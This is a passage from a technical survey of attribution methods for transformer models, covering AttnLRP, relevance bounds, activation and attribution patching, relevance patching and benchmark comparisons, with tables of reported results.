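The last row shows how far the output falls if the head cannot attend to a token. Masking token 1 raises the output from 5 to 8, because all the attention moves to the larger value. The constant-weights rule does not account for this shift and ranks token 1 first. AttnLRP scores token 2 slightly higher than token 1, because raising the first attention logit would lower the output. Masking gives token 1 a negative score, but none of the backward rules does.

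### Results on language models and image classifiers

In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on the language models LLaMA 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers. They reported that it was much more faithful than the alternatives, including methods that repeatedly alter the input, and that it took about as much computation as one backward pass. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients failed on the large transformers they tested.

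*Playing the network backward*, a 2026 comparison from the same Berlin institute, supports part of this. It applied many methods to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, using 565 test images with exact outlines of the objects. The table gives the share of attribution inside the outline, a pixel-flipping score (lower when removing the top-ranked pixels reduces the output faster), and the largest change in the map when the input changes slightly. The tunable methods used the settings that localized objects best, except the alpha-beta rule, which had fixed settings.

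| Method | Attribution inside the object | Pixel flipping, first 20% (lower is better) | Largest change under input noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.597 |
| Gamma rule | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |

AttnLRP had the best pixel-flipping score. The study's own method, a sharpened alpha-beta rule with constant attention weights, placed more attribution inside the objects (0.711) but scored only 7.48 on pixel flipping. The pixel-flipping result is fairly strong evidence that AttnLRP is faithful on this network, because it goes against the method the study proposes. However, replacing the constant attention weights in the sharpened rule with the full gradient through the attention block reduced its localization from 0.711 to 0.624.

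Grammar provides another check on attributions because it sometimes determines which word a model should rely on. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* (2025) used subject-verb agreement, with annotated correct answers, to compare AttnLRP, other relevance rules and two gradient methods on BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.

### Relevance that belongs to positions

Many transformers represent the order of tokens by adding a position vector to each token's vector. If a neuron has a relevance of 4, with 3 coming from the word and 1 from its position, a map that reports only the words' shares omits a quarter of the total. In 2025, *Revisiting LRP* pointed out that earlier rules for transformers ignored the position's share and so violated conservation.

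The paper fixes this by treating each input as a pair of a token and a position, with separate propagation rules for the common ways of encoding positions. Some models learn a vector for each position, and others use fixed vectors. Rotary encoding instead rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position, so positions affect the output only through the attention weights. A rule that holds those weights constant can give these positions no relevance, even if the model's answer depends on word order.

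### The order of multiplication

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, showed that AttnLRP's product rule violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. Their example is $y = x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4 and an output of 24. A network can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two:

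| Computation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1\,(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The halving at each product explains the difference. An input that passes through one product receives half of 24, and an input that passes through two receives a quarter. Integrated gradients with a zero reference gives each input 8 in both cases. Setting any input to zero removes the whole output, so leaving out one input at a time gives each input 24.

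The same ambiguity arises in linear attention, a variant without the softmax, which can be computed as either $(QK^T)V$ or $Q(K^TV)$. The queries receive a quarter of their gradient-times-input score with the first formula and half with the second. In one experiment, You and colleagues built both versions with shared weights and trained them to 85% accuracy on digits reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. AttnLRP's maps for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, although the networks gave identical outputs.

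In ordinary attention, the softmax between the two products fixes the order of multiplication. You and colleagues therefore could not run the same test on a standard transformer, and claim only that violations may occur there too. Even so, the example shows that the relative amounts AttnLRP assigns to queries, keys and values partly reflect how many products lie between them and the output.

### Comparison with leaving tokens out

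You and colleagues also compared both attention rules with masking on BERT, a 12-layer language model from 2018, which they had trained to classify texts. They used short sentences from film reviews (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). For every text, they masked one token at a time, recorded how far the predicted class's logit fell, and correlated these drops with the attribution scores. In a second test, they removed tokens cumulatively, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measured the gap between the two curves.

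| Method | SST: correlation with masking | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation with masking | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking one token | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Constant weights | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

The constant-weights rule agreed with masking much better than the other rule did on the short sentences, but the two rules were about equal on the long reviews. You et al. suggest that features in long texts are more correlated with one another.

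On IMDB, ranking tokens by their individual masking effects produced less than half the gap of either relevance rule, which suggests that those effects are not the true contributions. Removing one word from a long review often changes the model's output little because other words express the same opinion, so the drop understates the word's importance. Low agreement with masking is therefore weak evidence against a relevance rule. On SST, AttnLRP had the larger gap despite its much lower correlation with masking.

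You et al. attribute much of the error to the softmax rule and suggest two causes. One is that the softmax produces positive weights even when the attention logits are equal, and relevance sent through these default weights would not reflect evidence in the input. However, the rule assigns no relevance to attention logits of zero, so it is unclear how much of this default relevance reaches the tokens.

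The other cause is the linear approximation. With attention logits of 10 and 0, for example, the weights are almost exactly 1 and 0, and a small change to either logit barely changes them. Almost no relevance then reaches the keys, although masking the first token would move all the attention to the second. This is the saturation problem that DeepLIFT addressed in ReLU networks.

To find where the error arises, You and colleagues replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with constant weights in some layers only. On SST, changing a single layer helped most around layers 6 and 10. When they changed layers cumulatively, starting from the first, the results improved steeply from layer 6 onward. AttnLRP's rule may be better in the early layers. The replacement removes the softmax rule and sends the values the half of the relevance that AttnLRP gives to the attention weights, so the experiment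 cannot separate the two effects. They suggest deriving a single rule for a larger block of attention operations, which could reduce both problems, but have not developed one.

### Bounds on the scores

Other work has analysed how large relevance scores can become as they pass through many layers. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, write LRP as a product of propagation matrices whose columns sum to 1. For the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1 + \beta$ and a starting relevance of 1, they prove that after $t$ layers the positive scores add up to at most

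$$2^{t-1}(1+\beta)^t,$$

and the negative ones to at least $-2^{t-1}\beta(1+\beta)^{t-1}$. For $\beta = 0$, which is the z+ rule, every score lies between 0 and 1. The corresponding bound for the gradient contains the product of the sizes of all the weight matrices, whereas these bounds do not involve the weights at all.

The bounds matter for averages over many altered copies of an image, as in SmoothGrad. A standard inequality for averages of bounded numbers gives the required number of copies,

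$$m = \frac{(z_u - z_l)^2}{2t^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$

where $z_l$ and $z_u$ are the lowest and highest possible scores, $t$ is now the permitted error, and $\delta$ is the probability of exceeding it. Under the z+ rule, 185 copies keep the error in one pixel's score below 0.1 with 95% probability. This is not much of a guarantee for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, where the average score is about 0.00002. For $\beta = 1$ and ten layers, the possible range is already 786,432. The bounds are more useful for comparing rules than for choosing a number of copies.

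Binder and colleagues also measured how much two independent averages of 25 to 100 maps differed, using the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. One of their networks was Swin-V2-Tiny, an image transformer. In the results for the 2026 conference version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, the gradient's averages over 25 noisy copies differed about 10,757 times as much as those of the z+ rule. Rescaling every averaged map to the same length reduced this ratio to 1.7, so almost all of the gap came from the scale of the scores. After rescaling, the gradient's averages differed 0.7 times as much as those of the rule with alpha 2 and beta 1, and 0.2 times as much as those of the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1000$, so the gradient was more stable than either of these rules.

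They argue that the independence from weight sizes explains why LRP maps change so little when the later layers are randomized. The bounds do not establish this, because they limit the size of the scores but not which pixels receive them. For example, the identity matrix satisfies the bound for $\beta = 0$ but preserves every difference between two relevance vectors. Sixt and colleagues' account fits the observation better because it concerns the direction of the vectors.

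The paper proves that the largest singular value of a conserving matrix from $R$ neurons to $S$ neurons is at least $\sqrt{R/S}$. It also claims that $\sqrt{R/S}$ is always a singular value, but the earlier matrix $A$, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), is a counterexample. The formula gives 1, while the singular values of $A$ are about 1.005 and 0.298. Whether relevance vectors align depends on the gap between the largest singular value and the others, and neither this result nor the paper's upper bounds determine that gap.

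### What the matrix argument predicts

The rank-1 theorem applies to long products of non-negative matrices, so whether it covers a transformer rule depends first on the signs of the matrix entries. Attention weights are always positive, but the value matrices and feed-forward layers contain weights of both signs. If the linear layers use LRP-0, both the constant-weights rule and AttnLRP keep these signs, so the theorem does not imply that their maps ignore the later layers. To make the whole chain non-negative, a method would have to hold the attention weights constant and apply the z+ rule to every sum, including the weighted sum of the values and the additions to the residual stream. AttnLRP's softmax rule can produce negative entries whatever rule the linear layers use, as it did for the first attention logit in the two-token example.

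Attention rollout, a popular method that uses only the attention weights, is an extreme case. It multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers,

$$\tilde{A}^{(l)} = A^{(l)} \tilde{A}^{(l-1)},$$

and all their entries are positive. The calculation never uses the class, so the map is the same for every class even in a shallow network. With more layers, repeated averaging also makes the rows of the product more alike, so that all positions appear to draw on the same tokens. Achtibat and colleagues note that rollout is not specific to individual outputs. Later variants weight the attention by the gradient to make the map depend on the class.

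How much the gamma rule suppresses negative contributions depends on $\gamma$. The AttnLRP configuration that localized objects best on ViT-B/16 used $\gamma = 0.05$ in the linear layers, which leaves negative contributions almost intact. On Swin-V2-Tiny, Binder and colleagues show $\gamma = 10$ as too low and $\gamma = 1000$ as appropriate. At 1000, the rule is practically the same as z+, which ignores negative contributions.

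Small values of $\gamma$ can fail in transformers because relevance can reach neurons with negative sums. Suppose a neuron's inputs contribute 1 and −10.9. A ReLU would switch this neuron off, leaving it no relevance to pass on. Many transformers use smoother activation functions, and some of their linear layers have none, so the neuron may receive relevance. With $\gamma = 10$, the contributions become 11 and −10.9, their sum is 0.1, and the inputs receive 110 and −109 times the neuron's relevance. With $\gamma = 1000$, they receive about 1.01 and −0.01 times it. The larger value prevents extreme scores, but it also removes nearly all the linear layers' negative entries, which could have helped preserve the influence of the later layers.

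Residual connections slow the alignment. In the earlier two-neuron example with matrix $A$, sending half the relevance past each layer unchanged left 0.65 of the difference between two vectors after each step. At that rate, about 0.00003 of the difference would remain after the 24 residual connections in a 12-block transformer. If only a tenth of the relevance went through each layer, 0.93 of the difference would remain after each step and 0.18 after all 24. The influence of the class could then remain visible even under the z+ rule, depending on how much each layer adds to the residual stream.

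Token positions also matter, because only attention can mix the relevance of different tokens. Feed-forward layers and normalization handle each token separately, like a 1 × 1 convolution. Relevance maps for text usually give one number per token, the sum of the relevance within its vector, so they show only how relevance is divided between tokens. Many classifiers read their prediction from one token's vector, so relevance starts at a single position. If the relevance pattern within that vector aligned across classes before attention had spread it to other tokens, every class would produce the same division between tokens. The last layers of VGG-16, by contrast, can adjust relevance at many positions at once.

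### Measurements on a vision transformer

The available randomization measurement fits the prediction for rules that limit negative evidence. *Playing the network backward* applied cascading randomization to ViT-B/16. With attention weights and normalization factors held constant, maps from the alpha-beta rule (alpha 2, beta 1) still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals after the whole network was randomized, the highest of any method tested. The correlation between edge directions was 0.469. The rule's maps were also the steadiest under input noise, which may partly be because they depend only weakly on the network.

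This result is limited evidence about the later layers in particular. The rank correlation ignores the signs of the scores, and some similarity can come from the image itself. Randomizing the whole network also changes the early layers, so the result does not show how much the last blocks influenced the trained model.

The same study also described relevance propagation as a set of random routes from the output to the input, with a second player added to represent negative weights, and measured how much randomizing layers changed the distribution of whole routes. The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no route in common. The distance rose as soon as the first layer was randomized and then stayed near the value for a fully random network, even where the maps remained similar.

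This does not fix the maps, because with alignment, two sets of routes can differ in their first steps near the output and still reach the same pixels with the same probabilities. The study concludes that the maps still fail, and that the information is lost between the full calculation and its projection onto the pixels.

In a more direct test, Sixt and colleagues started two random relevance vectors at a late layer and compared them at earlier layers. No published study appears to have run this test on a transformer, though it would need only the trained weights and a few backward passes. Running it with the z+ rule, AttnLRP and the constant-weights rule would show how far residual connections delay the alignment of the two vectors, and whether the signed entries in the last two rules prevent it.

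## Attribution to components inside language models, 2023 to 2026

A backward pass that ends at the input also produces a score for every neuron, attention head and hidden state along the way. Researchers use these intermediate scores to study how a language model computes its answer. They can check the scores in a way that is hard with pixels, by replacing a component's activation with the one it has on another prompt, running the rest of the network, and measuring how the output changes.

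### Activation patching

This procedure is called activation patching. A common test task for it is indirect object identification, with prompts such as "After John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary". The second prompt exchanges the two names, which makes "John" right. The output measure $\mathcal{L}$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If $a_n(x)$ is the activation of component $n$ on the original prompt $x$, and $x'$ is the second prompt, the measured effect of the component is

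$$c_n = \mathcal{L}\big(x \mid a_n \leftarrow a_n(x')\big) - \mathcal{L}(x),$$

averaged over many pairs of prompts.

The replacement, unlike the black rectangle on the farmland image, is a value the network computes for an ordinary sentence. The resulting combination of values can still be unusual, because the other components are processing a different sentence.

Patching components one at a time takes a lot of compute because each component needs its own forward pass. In *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), it took 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes per task, while a gradient method took 100 to 1,000 backward passes.

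### Attribution patching as a reference method

In 2023 Neel Nanda proposed a cheaper estimate, attribution patching. It treats $\mathcal{L}$ as a linear function of the component's activation near its actual value. The effect of the replacement is then approximately the size of the change times the slope:

$$\hat{c}_n = \big(a_n(x') - a_n(x)\big)^T \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_n}\right|_{x}.$$

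Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for all components at once.

Apart from the sign, this is gradient times input with a reference other than zero. Arora and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers had rediscovered an existing method under a new name, and that it equals integrated gradients with a single step. The reference is a real second input, so there is no need to choose between black and grey to represent the absence of signal. But the scores still depend on which second prompt is chosen. A component that does the same thing for both prompts scores 0, just as a black pixel does with a black reference, so the scores can explain why the model ranks "Mary" above "John" but not why it predicts a name at all.

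A suitable reference is less obvious inside a layer. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) applied integrated gradients separately to the attention and feed-forward parts of layers in BERT, then checked whether the combined scores matched those for the whole layer. The reference for the attention part mattered most, and agreement was best when they used the embedding of the token whose new representation they were explaining as that reference.

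### Where the linear estimate fails

Attribution patching multiplies the change in activation between two prompts by the slope at the original prompt, so the estimate fails when the output is saturated there. Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens with values 1 and 0. The attention logit is 6 for the first token and 0 for the second, so the head outputs 0.9975. If the second prompt changes the first logit to −6, the output falls to 0.0025, a change of −0.995. The slope at the original prompt is only 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates a change of −12 × 0.0025 = −0.03.

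Edin and colleagues consider this saturation a major reason gradients fail in language models. Their method, GIM, divides the attention logits by 2 when it computes the softmax's slope but leaves the forward pass unchanged. In the example, the estimate becomes −0.27, which is better but still far too small.

With a smooth activation function, the linear estimate can even have the wrong sign. GPT-2 uses the GELU, which multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal number is below $z$. Changing $z$ from −1 to 2 raises the output by 2.11. But the GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, and its slope at −1 is −0.083, so the linear estimate of the change is 3 × (−0.083), or about −0.25.

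Normalization causes a different kind of error. In the earlier example, which divides (3, 4) by its length, the first output is 0.6 and its derivative with respect to the first entry is 0.128. If patching changes the vector to (−3, 4), that output drops by 1.2 to −0.6, but the linear estimate of the drop is only 0.77.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nanda found attribution patching fails notably on the residual stream, whose large activations pass through normalization layers. It also did poorly on the first feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, which works as an extension of the token embedding.

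### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues kept the formula and replaced the slope. In layer-wise relevance propagation, a component's relevance is its activation times a coefficient, $R_i = a_i \rho_i$. Their method, relevance patching or RelP, uses that coefficient in place of the gradient:

$$\hat{c}_n = \big(a_n(x') - a_n(x)\big)^T \rho_n.$$

The method used LRP-0 for linear layers and treated normalization factors as constants. For activation functions, it held the ratio of output to input constant. The method halved the signal where a model multiplies two activations in a gate, and propagated it through attention as an ordinary gradient.

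These rules would change nothing in a ReLU network without normalization, because the LRP-0 coefficient is the gradient. GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of language models, have no gates, so for them any improvement over attribution patching must come from the rules for normalization and activation functions. In the GELU example, holding the ratio constant gives 0.48, which is too small but has the right sign. In the normalization example, holding the length at 5 gives −6/5 = −1.2, which is exact because both vectors have length 5. If patching only doubled the vector to (6, 8), the true change would be zero. The gradient gives zero in that case, but the constant-length rule gives 0.6. Two prompts that differ only in the order of two names probably produce vectors of similar length, which would favour the constant-length rule.

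To test the method, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for eight models and correlated the measured effects with both estimates. AtP stands for attribution patching:

| Model | Feed-forward outputs: AtP | RelP | Residual stream: AtP | RelP | Attention outputs: AtP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
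| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

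Relevance patching agreed with the measured effects better than the gradient's estimates did in 23 of the 24 comparisons, the exception being attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The improvement was largest for feed-forward outputs, where the gradient's estimates for GPT-2 Large were unrelated to the measured effects. On Qwen2-7B, by far the largest of the eight models, no correlation exceeded 0.63, so the results for small models may not carry over to larger ones. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size, since it would be the same if every estimate were ten times too large.

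They also looked for circuits, small sets of components that can produce a behaviour without the rest of the model. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, they scored features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few units that are easier to interpret. On 100 held-out sentences, circuits found by relevance patching preserved the model's performance about as well as those found by integrated gradients with 10 steps, using a fraction of the computation.

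### Testing sets of components

Agreement with activation patching is an imperfect test of an attribution method, because patching can miss components that matter. If either of two components is enough to produce the output, as with the inputs of the small saturated network, replacing only one has no effect.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark therefore tests sets of components. A method ranks the components, and the test keeps the top-ranked ones and replaces the others with their values from the second prompt. The benchmark's score, CPR, is the logit difference after replacement divided by the original, averaged over sets containing 0.1% to 100% of the components. A random ranking scores about 0.25. Scores can exceed 1 because some components reduce the logit difference. If three components contribute 3, 2 and −4, the full model's logit difference is 1, but the first two alone give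 5. So a method scores higher if it identifies negative contributions, which the z+ rule discards.

Arora and colleagues ran the benchmark on four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, with 12 combinations of model and task. They added a second measure, compactness, which counts how often the right answer still wins and gives more weight to small sets. These are averages on the validation data, where the components are attention heads, feed-forward blocks and the input:

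| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Relevance patching, constant attention weights | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relevance patching, ordinary gradient through attention | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Activation patching, one component at a time | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

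The third row is closest to what Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran. In Arora and colleagues' implementation, relevance patching differs from AttnLRP mainly in that it doesn't halve the signal at each product inside attention. Without the halving, relevance can grow at each attention layer, which may give too much weight to long routes through the network. The effect depends on the model. On indirect object identification, relevance patching scored 1.41 and AttnLRP 1.40 for GPT-2 Small. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, AttnLRP scored 1.35, while relevance patching scored 0.25, no better than chance.

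AttnLRP and integrated gradients also beat one-at-a-time activation patching, although both only approximate the effects of replacing activations. A method can therefore find sets of components better than its correlation with single replacements suggests. When Arora and colleagues instead restored one component at a time to its original value while the rest of the network processed the second prompt, the average was only 0.28. A low average is expected if the components need each other, like the two inputs of the minimum network.

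Matryoshka attribution learns the ranking. Each component $i$ has a score $s_i$, and every training step draws a random number $k$ of components to keep. The component's output becomes a mixture of its own value, with weight $\alpha_i$, and its value from the second prompt, with weight $1 - \alpha_i$, where

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k.$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps each weight between 0 and 1, and the constant $c_k$ makes the weights add up to $k$. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. Because $k$ varies, a single ranking has to work for sets of every size.

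The method is closely related to the ones it outperformed. If $\ell$ is the training loss, its derivative with respect to a score is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i} = \sigma'_i\,(g_i - \bar{g}),$$

where $\sigma'_i$ is the slope of the sigmoid, $g_i$ is the gradient times the difference between the component's two values, and $\bar{g}$ is a weighted average of these products. Each step is thus a form of attribution patching on a network in which the other components are already partly replaced. Arora and colleagues proved that the expected first step of plain gradient descent gives a version of integrated gradients with extra weight on the middle of the path. With the learning switched off, the method averaged 1.33, about the same as integrated gradients. Most of its advantage therefore comes from updating the scores as the set of kept components changes.

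The comparison favours Matryoshka attribution because its training objective is close to what the benchmark measures. Its lead also depends on the measure. When Arora and colleagues ranked individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on an addition task, Matryoshka attribution had a CPR of 5.52, compared with 1.19 for AttnLRP and 0.99 for integrated gradients. On compactness, integrated gradients led, 0.51 to 0.46. The learned scores in these experiments describe a whole task, whereas a backward rule can explain a single prediction.

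### What patching reveals about the backward pass

Tests on images compare scores only at the pixels, after the backward pass has gone through every layer. Patching measures effects at each depth. Because a late component's score depends on a few steps of the backward pass and an early component's on nearly all of them, researchers can see where a rule starts to go wrong. In the benchmark, the weak gradient methods disagreed with Matryoshka attribution about feed-forward blocks but not about attention heads. Similarly, in GPT-2 Large, the gradient's estimates were worst for feed-forward outputs.

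The measured effects also depend on the weights of the later layers. In the two-class network from the first section, swapping the rows of the last weight matrix reverses which hidden neuron matters to class B, so a rule that ignored those weights would be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

However, neither comparison ran this test of changed weights or included the z+ rule. All the relevance rules they tested keep negative contributions, so these rules' success is compatible with the rank-1 theorem but does not test its prediction for transformers. Each prompt pair also came with a single question, such as "Mary or John?" A stricter test would use two questions about the same prompt and check whether the scores change between them as the measured effects do.

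### Working without a second prompt

For many real prompts there is no natural partner that changes one fact and leaves the rest alone. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, do without one. They start from the last-layer weights that lead into the chosen token's logit and carry this vector backward through the network, with activations held fixed. The score of an input token is the product of its embedding $x$ with the vector $t^{(0)}$ that arrives there:

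$$S = x^T t^{(0)}.$$

At an attention head, the method splits the signal among queries, keys and values in proportions that add up to 1. AttnLRP uses shares of one quarter, one quarter and one half, respectively, and the method also takes its treatment of the softmax from AttnLRP.

Jantsch and colleagues tested the scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by setting token embeddings to zero. They compared the probability of the correct answer when only the top-ranked tokens remained with its probability when those tokens were missing. A larger difference is better:

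| Method | Factual completions | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The new method scored best on all three datasets, but the comparison included no form of LRP, the most similar method, so it does not show whether the new method improves on LRP. Average attention scored nearly as well on reading comprehension, although attention weights are the same whichever answer is being explained. As with photographs of a single object, a method can do well on this task by finding the relevant passage without explaining why the model chose its answer.

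Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) focused on that choice in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. They used AttnLRP to study why models fail on standard benchmarks, and attributed the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of a better one, a subtraction like the one in contrastive LRP for images. They traced relevance both to the input and between hidden states in successive layers, for prompts that averaged more than 12,000 tokens in one benchmark.

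Finding the two tokens, one wrong and one better, was difficult. Four language models proposed the first token at which an answer went wrong, and people checked the cases where at least two of the models agreed. Substituting the better token at that point had to put the answer back on track, and the wrong token's logit had to exceed the better token's by more than 1.

| Benchmark | Ability tested | Failures | Share with a usable pair |
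|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | long tasks with tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | programming | 270 | 19.6% |

Only about 196 of the 926 failures met these conditions. Even among these, the attributions were informative for only some failures, and Tan and colleagues concluded that the approach is not universally applicable. When an error develops gradually over many tokens, there may be no point at which a single token could have corrected it.
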